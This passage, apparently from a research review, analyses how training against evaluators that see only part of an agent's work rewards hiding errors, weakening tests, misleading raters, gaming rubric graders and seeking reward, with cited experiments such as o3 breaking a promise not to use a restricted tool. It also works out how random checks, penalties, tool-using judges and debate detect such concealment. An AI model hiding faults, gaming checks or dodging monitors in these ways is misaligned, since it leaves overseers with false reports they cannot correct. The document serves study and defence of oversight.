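Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The user sees only the log. The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 5 + r if the agent hides the error message. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

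Let p_H be the probability that a user who reads such a log gives to a hidden failure. The user scores the log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). An open failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore scores higher whenever

p_H < 5/(5 + r).

If r = 1, the user has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before training stops favoring hiding errors. Suppose the installation works half the time and the user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. Attempting the installation openly has a true and observed value of 3.5. Hiding any error has a true value of 3 but an observed value of 4.5, so training selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

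More suspicion helps in that case but causes a different failure, overjustification, when the installation rarely works. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point. A user with p_H = 90% scores the resulting log at −4.4 because it looks like a cover-up. Attempting the installation openly has a true and observed value of −2.5, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding one. If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no value of p_H leads to the best policy. Attempting the installation and hiding any error always looks better than stopping, since a failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a better one.

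In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a mathematics package. Installing Python earns 1 point, adding NumPy earns 5 more, and a failed attempt loses 1. The normal log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also produce a verbose log that proves success, but this subtracts r points because the user dislikes reading it.

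Let p_D be the probability that the user assigns to a successful NumPy installation when the log doesn't mention one. The user scores such a log at 1 + 5p_D. An agent that stops after Python gets that score every time. An agent that attempts the installation with the normal log gets it only when the attempt succeeds, so training never selects this policy, even though it is the best one. If the installation works half the time and r = 1, a user trusting enough to have p_D above 30% gets an agent that doesn't try to install NumPy, while a user with p_D below 30% gets one that writes verbose logs.

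Lang and colleagues simulated both tasks while varying the penalty and the user's beliefs. The learned policies matched the predicted thresholds in every CUDA case and in all but four NumPy cases. The results confirm the algebra in a toy setting where the user behaves exactly as the theory assumes. A later section covers experiments with real language models.

### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

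Part of the problem is that standard RLHF treats raters' choices as if they had seen everything the agent did. If the developer knew what raters believed when they saw each log, the learning program could attribute each score to the runs they had in mind, but even this would not always recover their values. In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the user considers both equally likely, their choices depend only on the average value of the two, which is 11. Those choices fit the true values of 11 and 11, but they fit equally well if a success with error messages left on is worth 1 and a success with them switched off is worth 21. An agent trained on the second pair of values would learn to switch off the error messages.

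Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and describe it as

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here ker B is the set of changes to run values that average to zero under every belief and so leave raters' choices the same. The function Γ adds up the values of the stages in a run, and im Γ is the set of changes that these sums can produce. If the only change in both sets is zero, comparisons determine the value of every run up to a constant.

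The NumPy task has no ambiguity, even though the user can't distinguish a silent success from an agent that stopped after Python. All runs are made up of the same stages, so the value of stopping can be calculated from runs the user does recognise. That value and the user's average for the two cases determine the value of a silent success.

Lang and colleagues tested this repair by building the user's exact beliefs into the learning program and comparing it with standard RLHF in four settings, with r = 1.

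| Task and chance of success | User's belief after an uninformative log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install openly | Stop after driver | Stop after driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stop after Python | Install, normal log | Install, normal log |
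| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Install, verbose log | Install, normal log | Install, normal log |

Standard RLHF never found the best policy, but the belief-aware version found it in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in one of the three, the second CUDA setting, to luck, because the ambiguity was present there too. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values when there is no ambiguity. If there is ambiguity, the learned values can lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

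Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every possible run of 1,000 steps. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. A run's true worth is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person values it. The person's feedback is the same sum, calculated from the features they believe are present. In an early experiment they cite, raters watching a video gave good scores to a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows those raters believed the hand had grasped the ball can still infer from the scores that they value grasping.

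The ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs, across everything they are shown, cover the combinations of features that can really occur. This condition would fail for the invoicing run if raters who read only final replies never considered that an agent might weaken a test. Their scores would then contain no information about how bad that is. Lang and Forré also show that the developer's model of the raters' beliefs doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent their actual beliefs. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this. To use the method, a developer would also need some way to tell which features a run really has, such as whether the agent weakened a test.

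### Good habits in unseen text

Premise 3 fails if the same habits produce both the seen and unseen parts of an output. A policy that learns to check its figures in the first half of a report may also check them in the second. In some tasks, the evaluator could also detect neglect in the unseen part from its effect on the seen part. An agent that makes a careless error early in a long calculation will usually reach a wrong final answer, and an evaluator that knows the right answer will notice.

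Wang and Huang include such habits in their model. The score drives a share λ of the policy's behaviour, and goals the policy has already absorbed drive the remaining 1 − λ. In the effort example, with equal weight on the score and the true goals, the seen half gets a weight of 1 and the unseen half 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5, the policy's best split is 8/2 and the true value falls by only 5%. If λ is 0.9, the split is 9.9/0.1 and the loss is 23%. Wang and Huang prove that the unseen part gets less effort than it should whenever λ is above zero, but the proof depends on their assumption that the two parts always compete for a fixed budget.

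Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, drop that assumption. They derive a formula for how any trait of a policy's outputs changes when the reward doesn't mention it. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

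Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Here, the trait is the quality of the ending. Suppose half of a policy's reports have good openings, half have good endings, and 80% of the reports with good openings also have good endings. A training step that raises the share of good openings from 50% to 60% multiplies the probability of reports with good openings by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. The share of good endings rises from 50% to 56%, although nobody rewarded endings. If only 20% of the reports with good openings had good endings, the same step would lower the share of good endings to 44%.

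Soubki and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward was the same throughout, but the unrewarded trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. They also trained a small language model to answer arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests.

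Good habits are therefore most likely to carry over from openings to endings early in training, when both still depend on the same general skill. But in the first example, once every report has a good opening, only 80% have good endings, and the score doesn't reward improving the other 20%. If the policy can then improve its openings further by putting less effort into the endings, the correlation between the two turns negative and the endings get worse.

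### Penalties for drifting from the original model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to outputs. If π₀ is the original model, r(v(y)) is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty, the policy that does best overall is

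π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)·exp[r(v(y))/β].

This gives more protection than one might expect, because two outputs with the same view get the same score. Training therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays as it was in the original model. In theory, then, training changes how common each view is but not the mix of outputs behind it.

That mix may already contain concealment. Suppose the original model repairs the invoicing program honestly in 20% of runs, weakens the test in 5% and reports failure in the other 75%. The honest and tampered runs end with the same reply, which scores 1, while a report of failure scores 0. With β = 1, training raises the share of tampered runs from 5% to 9.5%. With β = 0.1, it raises the share to 20% and nearly eliminates reports of failure. The share can't rise above 20%, because tampered runs made up 20% of the runs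 that looked successful at the start.

Real training only approximates this solution. If the penalty is very weak or absent, nothing keeps the mix from changing. Weakening a test is also easier than repairing a difficult calculation, so it may earn the reward more reliably, in which case training will reinforce it more often. The penalty works best when the original model almost never conceals anything, but training may then never produce a tampered run. Premise 4 would then fail, because the policy wouldn't discover the higher score.

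Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a different restriction would remove the harm altogether. If the machine has to leave every attribute the goal doesn't mention exactly as it was, any gain on a suitably chosen goal is a real gain. A KL penalty is a poor substitute because it measures how much the probabilities of outputs have changed, not how much harm the change does. An edit to one test may take three steps in a thousand and add very little to the penalty.

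### A policy that doesn't know what the evaluator sees

Training reinforces whatever raised the score, so a policy can adapt to where its evaluator stops reading even if it has no information about where that is. For instance, it can adapt to a fixed limit of 412 tokens without representing the limit in any way.

Uncertainty about what the evaluator will see protects the unseen part if the limit really varies. Suppose the evaluator reads one half of each report, chosen at random after the policy has written it. The average score is then ½√e₁ + ½√e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the efforts on the two halves, and a 5/5 split maximizes it. If the evaluator reads the first half 80% of the time, the split that maximizes the score is about 9.4/0.6, and the true value falls by 14%. A policy can exploit a difference in the odds without predicting each choice. Unpredictable checks, which a later section covers,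 work only if they reach every part often enough.

A policy that forms beliefs about its evaluator could adapt faster, for instance by using a description of the grading rules in its prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that training on scores is the main cause of such behaviour, because tracking the grader's criteria earns a high reward under almost any scoring rule. It cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about its grader over the course of a training run. If the hypothesis is right, keeping the evaluator's view secret may help less as training continues, because the policy will be more inclined to act on anything it learns about that view.

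### An evaluator that knows the policy

An evaluator that knows how often a policy neglects its unseen work could correct its scores for that neglect. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if a rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the probabilities. Such a rater could even score the policy correctly on average without looking at any output. Lang and colleagues describe this case as unrealistic.

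Even an approximate discount can help a developer choose between finished policies. It doesn't help when training compares outputs from a single policy, and neither does any other knowledge of that policy's average quality. GRPO, for example, rewards an attempt for scoring above its group's average, so subtracting the same amount from every score in the group changes nothing. In the effort example, suppose the evaluator knows the policy's current split and adds the true value of the unseen half at that split to every score. At 5/5 it adds 2.24. A report that happens to have a 6/4 split still scores higher than the others, so training shifts the policy towards 6/4, where the evaluator adds only 2. This continues until the split is 10/0. By then the policy has lost 29% of its true value, even though the evaluator was right about its average quality at every stage.

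Better beliefs about a policy can help raters when its outputs look different to them. A rater who knows that silent logs often follow failures will prefer a log that shows a success. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. The paper also gives a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short, based on the gap between raters' beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. In simulations, it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the agent would act optimally. A developer could therefore tell raters what an audit found about the policy's unseen work, and update this information regularly because the policy changes during training.

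## Experiments on policies trained against evaluators with partial views

Researchers can test the argument that training on a partial view rewards neglect and concealment. They would train two copies of one policy against the same evaluator and vary only how much of each output the evaluator reads. For example, it might read one copy's reports in full and only the first half of the other's. A separate judge, whose scores were not used in training, would then read all the reports in full and grade their endings.

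The judge would also have to grade endings from before training. Suppose those endings score 60 out of 100, and training with the full view raises the score to 80. If the score stays at 60 after training with the half view, that training has only failed to improve the part the evaluator didn't read. If the score drops to 50, the training has made that part worse.

The best-known experiments depart from this design. Qi and colleagues varied the amount of text when they used DPO to train policies on truncated answers, but the preference labels still reflected whole answers, and the benchmark did not score endings separately.

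### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. A person compared pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, and a program inferred a reward from these choices. The developers wanted one robot to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The cause was the raters' partial view, a flat image that showed too little depth for them to distinguish a real grasp from an apparent one. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This is an informal version of the ideal test, because they improved the view and the behaviour improved too. However, it is a single case, and OpenAI gives no success rates.

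Watching only a small sample of behaviour doesn't have to cause such failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues behind this project, reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while it accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The learned reward covered the behaviour nobody had watched. In the grasping task, by contrast, a rater could have watched every clip and still been wrong.

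### Raters with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a policy more convincing without making it more accurate. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, the policy wrote a program to solve a given problem.

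For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded a coding model of the same size if its program passed the two easiest of the problem's tests (34 on average). They chose this rule to imitate human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

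They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers could consult the story but had only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it at Brysbaert's average reading speed. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from chat preferences | Programming |
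|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the outputs' actual accuracy. With the first reward model, raters did worse than chance after the policy was trained. They were still making an effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds instead of 540).

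Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The main result resembles what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, though Wen and colleagues compared the trained policy with the original rather than with the best possible policy.

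### The stories missing from training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the code behind this study and repeated part of the reading experiment. They found two places where text was missing.

First, the code truncated each story to about 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, although Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and truncated versions. In 86% to 88% of cases, it judged that the truncated story contained too little information to answer the question. A policy that guessed in those cases and answered correctly in all others would reach an accuracy of only 56% or 57%.

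Second, neither reward model was given any of the story. Each was given only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

Using roughly the original setup, Fluri and colleagues found the same pattern as Wen and colleagues, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. Their trained policies also chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even the starting policy that Wen and colleagues published chose B in 88.5% of cases.

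Fluri and colleagues then made the setup more realistic. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, prompted for step-by-step reasoning, and switched to Llama 3.1, which has a much longer context window. They made these changes only for the reward model trained on chat preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

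### The run that did not fit

Another run complicates the explanation. Fluri and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but went back to truncating the policy's stories and withholding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, but did not fall as the reward rose.

The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but it is not enough to explain the fall in accuracy. In their summary, Fluri and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their own run contradicts this. Unless the difference was due to chance, the older model or the older prompts must also have contributed, and the researchers did not test these two changes separately. Each run with the longer context needed about eight high-end processors for three days, which limited how many runs they could do.

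Accuracy fell by only about two points in the earlier run. It had almost no room to fall, because a policy that lacks the information to answer a two-option question can't reliably do worse than 50%. The fact that accuracy didn't fall in the later run is therefore weak evidence that the policy had stopped exploiting the reward model. Rising reward with flat accuracy could still mean that the arguments were becoming more persuasive without becoming more truthful.

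The two runs with Llama 3.1 come close to the ideal test, because they used the same model and an answer key measured accuracy independently. But the runs differ in what the policy read as well as in what the reward model read. To isolate the effect of the evaluator's view, researchers would have to give the policy the whole story in both runs and withhold it from the reward model in one. The gap between 72% and about 50% arose because accuracy failed to improve in one run, not because it fell. The missing text was also the source rather than part of the output, since the reward model received the policy's answer and argument.

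Fluri and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design, saying that realistic human evaluation involves truncation and limited information. Wen added that human judges in an earlier study did not have the whole story either. Fluri and colleagues object that those judges had other sources of information, and that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing stories.

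The reply is partly convincing, because raters with three minutes can't read a whole story. But they can look up the passage an argument relies on, which a reward model without the story cannot do. The reply is less convincing about the policy's input. Limits on a rater's time don't require the policy to answer questions about stories it has barely seen, and a policy that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by sounding better.

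Fluri and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but they dispute that the study shows how strongly those incentives act in ordinary RLHF, where the policy can often earn the reward by being right. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so they have not refuted its finding that people approved more wrong answers after training.

### Two tests out of 34

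The programming task is a better test of a partial view of the output, although the view consists of test results rather than text. The reward depended on the program's behaviour in two tests, while the full set of tests measured behaviour that did not affect the reward. For such a task, a control trained on true correctness would differ only in how many tests counted towards the reward.

Raters approved many more programs after training, but average correctness barely improved. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set, whereas the original policy's program passed 58.3%. A decline in unseen quality would look like this, but the researchers chose the example to illustrate how raters could go wrong.

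Truncation affected this task too. The code cut off about a third of the prompts at 384 tokens and capped the programs at the same length. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the cap may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Wen and colleagues found that the trained policy's wrong programs were less readable than the original policy's. Some of the raters' extra errors may therefore come from the cap on the policy's output rather than from the narrow reward. Fluri and colleagues did not retrain a policy on this task to test this.

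### Graders that read the whole answer

Scores can also rise without real improvement even when the grader sees the whole answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an AI grader judged the answer to meet. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same answers with the same rubrics.

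Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

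The graders and the panel received identical material, including the whole answer, so a partial view was not the cause. The weak grader tended to credit a criterion when the answer met only part of it, implied it without stating it, or merely discussed the right topic. In Xu's terms, these are failures of knowledge or utilisation.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no stronger grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. For an answer o to a prompt x with rubric C, the gap per token is

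[log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C)] / (length of o).

When the average gap is close to zero, the policy behaves much the same with or without the rubric. With the weak grader, the average gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's own scores kept rising. A developer could use the point where the gap stops improving to decide when to stop training.

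Some problems remained even with the strong grader. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria for being correct or avoiding something undesirable.

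Here, the qualities that the score largely ignored fell below their starting level, as the theory of incomplete goals predicts. However, the grader read the complete text and only its criteria were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each configuration, and they describe the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline as correlational.

Such a decline may take time to appear. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of training on mathematics, the reward from a small fine-tuned verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's for about 450 steps before the two diverged, so a short experiment would have missed the gap. The study compared different verifiers and did not vary how much of the output they saw.

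Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to exaggerate its findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. Because the comparison changed how the judge scored the work, the result doesn't show whether a fuller view alone would have helped.

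*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a known bias to an AI grader to study how training exploits that bias. Researchers could instead limit how much of each answer the grader reads and directly measure the effect of a partial view.

### Learning what the grader wants

A policy may also act on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to such beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader prefers a feature f, such as a certain coding style, while the users or the developer prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The researchers then calculated

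grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

A larger gap means the model sides more with the grader. The experiment used documents because a model may disbelieve a preference stated in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience does not explain the result. To check the method, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

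In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

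The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before fine-tuning on the documents. The main change was that it usually kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This honesty might not last if the model came to believe nobody was grading it.

These experiments changed the model's beliefs about what the grader preferred, but not about how much the grader read. The same method could test the effect of beliefs about how much the grader reads, for instance with documents stating that it reads only final replies. If reward-seeking also makes a model sensitive to how much the grader sees, the late version should neglect or conceal more of its work outside the final replies than the early version does.

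The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It was trained differently from the model in the original experiment, so the amount or kind of reinforcement learning may matter.

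Varied training may be one factor. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training, and test it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, provided that training is diverse enough. It must be present at the start, however. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, training could not increase a trait that none of the available outputs displayed.

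## Random checks and evaluators that choose what to read

An evaluator that can read only 100 of a run's 1,000 steps can still vary which 100 it reads. If it always reads the first 100, nothing in the other 900 can lower the score. If a program instead picks the 100 at random after the run ends, every step has a 10% chance of being read, so the policy can't count on a fault going unread in any of them.

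### How much to read

Suppose that five steps in a tampered invoicing run would each reveal the fault to a judge that read them. If the judge reads m of the 1,000 steps at random, it reads at least one of the five with probability

1 − C(995, m)/C(1000, m) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/1000)⁵,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps from n. Reading 100 steps gives a 41% chance, and reaching 90% takes about 370. If only one step reveals the fault, 100 steps give a 10% chance and reaching 90% takes 900. With 50 revealing steps, 100 are enough 99.5% of the time. Random checks are therefore much better at finding widespread neglect than a single hidden act.

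These figures assume the judge recognises every revealing step it reads. If it recognises 80% of them, the 41% falls to 34%. Isolated steps are also hard to understand, so a developer might prefer to show the judge 100 consecutive steps from a random starting point. But if the five revealing steps are next to each other, the block includes at least one of them only about 12% of the time.

### Making concealment unprofitable

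Suppose tampering raises a run's score by g if the judge misses it, and the developer subtracts a penalty F if the judge catches it. With detection probability p, tampering changes the average score by g − pF, so it stops paying only when

pF > g.

The penalty has to exceed 2.4 times the gain at p = 41% and 10 times the gain at p = 10%. If the evaluator never sees the revealing steps, p is 0 and no penalty is large enough.

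The condition resembles the one for a fine, but a training penalty is harder to set. People can respond to a fine they have only heard about, whereas a policy learns mainly from penalties it has received. If it tampers in one run in 200 and the judge catches a tenth of those, it receives one penalty in 2,000 runs, while training rewards the nine tampered runs that the judge missed. The developer also rarely knows the gain g, which is large if the agent would otherwise have honestly reported failure and zero if it would have made a correct repair with the same score.

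A high penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of honest runs, the condition becomes (p − f)F > g, and the agent may learn never to edit a test, even one that is wrong. The penalty may also lead the policy to conceal faults differently rather than stop concealing them. With F = 5g, tampering that leaves five revealing steps loses more than it gains on average, but tampering that leaves only one still gains more than it loses.

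### Combining partial and full readings

A developer can have a cheap judge score every run from a partial view and pay for full readings of a random few. Let mᵢ be the verdict predicted for run i from the cheap judge's reading, Yᵢ the verdict after a full reading, φᵢ the known probability of a full reading, and Rᵢ 1 if the full reading took place and 0 otherwise. The estimated average quality of n runs is then

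(1/n) Σᵢ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)].

If a cheap judge's predictions give a success rate of 80%, and full readings of a random tenth of the runs average 5 points lower than its predictions for those same runs, the corrected estimate is 75%. This estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the cheap judge is, as long as the full readings give the right verdicts, every run has some chance of being read in full, and the prediction for each run doesn't use that run's full verdict.

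*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compares this method with the common practice of measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every agent's score. It cites an analysis in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of successful web tasks when the runs were short, but 18% to 48% when they were long, though length may not have been the cause. In a partly simulated test with four agents, the one-off correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random full readings, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

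Real error rates vary between samples too. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within permitted limits. Its judge cleared 65.4% of acceptable runs in an existing dataset. The researchers then had people label 100 of the benchmark's own runs, found that the judge cleared 90.5% of the acceptable ones, and used that figure to correct the scores.

The most efficient plan is to read a run in full more often when the cheap judge is unsure about it, while giving every run a minimum probability of being read. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, however, reading all runs with equal probability gave a variance only about 8% higher than the ideal plan. The minimum matters more when policies conceal faults, because the cheap judge confidently passes well-hidden faults. If reviewers read only the cases that look suspicious, their findings can't be generalised to the rest. *Transect* (2026),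 a tool for analysing agents' runs, acknowledges this limit for its own targeted checks. Even if a reviewer finds no errors in a random sample of only ten verdicts, the judge's true error rate could still be as high as 31%.

The formula could also score each run for training, although Ameur and colleagues use it only for averages. Suppose a tampered run is worth 0, the cheap judge gives it 1, and the chance of a full reading is 10%. The run scores 1 without the full reading and 1 + 10(0 − 1) = −9 with it, so its average score is 0. On average, the penalty exactly cancels the gain from tampering, and the developer doesn't have to know the gain in advance. However, the scores would be very noisy, and a training method that caps extreme scores would remove much of the correction.

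### Judges that search, run code and inspect

Random reading is wasteful when a judge can search. In the invoicing run, the judge could list every edit to a test file and read only those steps, or restore the original tests and run them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* describes this as a loop in which the judge chooses a check and uses the result to decide what to check next. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, opens the files an agent produced, goes through the agent's steps and investigates suspicious passages.

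In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this access helps. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they recreated the final state of the agent's environment for the judge to inspect. The table gives F1 scores for two models judging with and without tools.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
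|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth web research | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| All seven task types | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every type of task, but the final scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that called every run a success would have an F1 of 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini did with them, although Shi and colleagues state that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best ordinary judges. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of interaction raised its scores, especially when it started with few. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort helped less consistently, with scores of 72.4, 76.0 and 73.8 at low, medium and high effort.

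### Following the output's own signposts

A judge that chooses what to read needs clues about where to look. Headings, summaries and an agent's list of its main changes are convenient, but the policy wrote them. If the judge reads only the steps that the agent marks as important, the policy controls what the judge sees, and the judge cannot detect a fault in an unmarked step. Suppose the judge spends 80 of its 100 readings on marked steps and draws the other 20 at random. Its chance of finding at least one of five unmarked revealing steps is then about 10%, compared with 41% if it draws all 100 at random.

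Records made by a program, such as a list of changed files, are harder for the policy to manipulate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use, since otherwise the two may agree only because they relied on the same outdated source.

### Debate as a guide to the decisive passage

A developer can also have a second AI system search for faults and show them to the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to compete for a judge's verdict. When an answer is too long for the judge to read, the agents reveal small parts of it. An opponent of the invoicing agent could point to the three steps that weakened the test, and the judge would read those steps and the agent's defence. The method requires that the agents can't fake the passages they reveal, and it assumes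 that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random non-blank pixels. Two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With random pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% for six pixels and 48.2% for four. With debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

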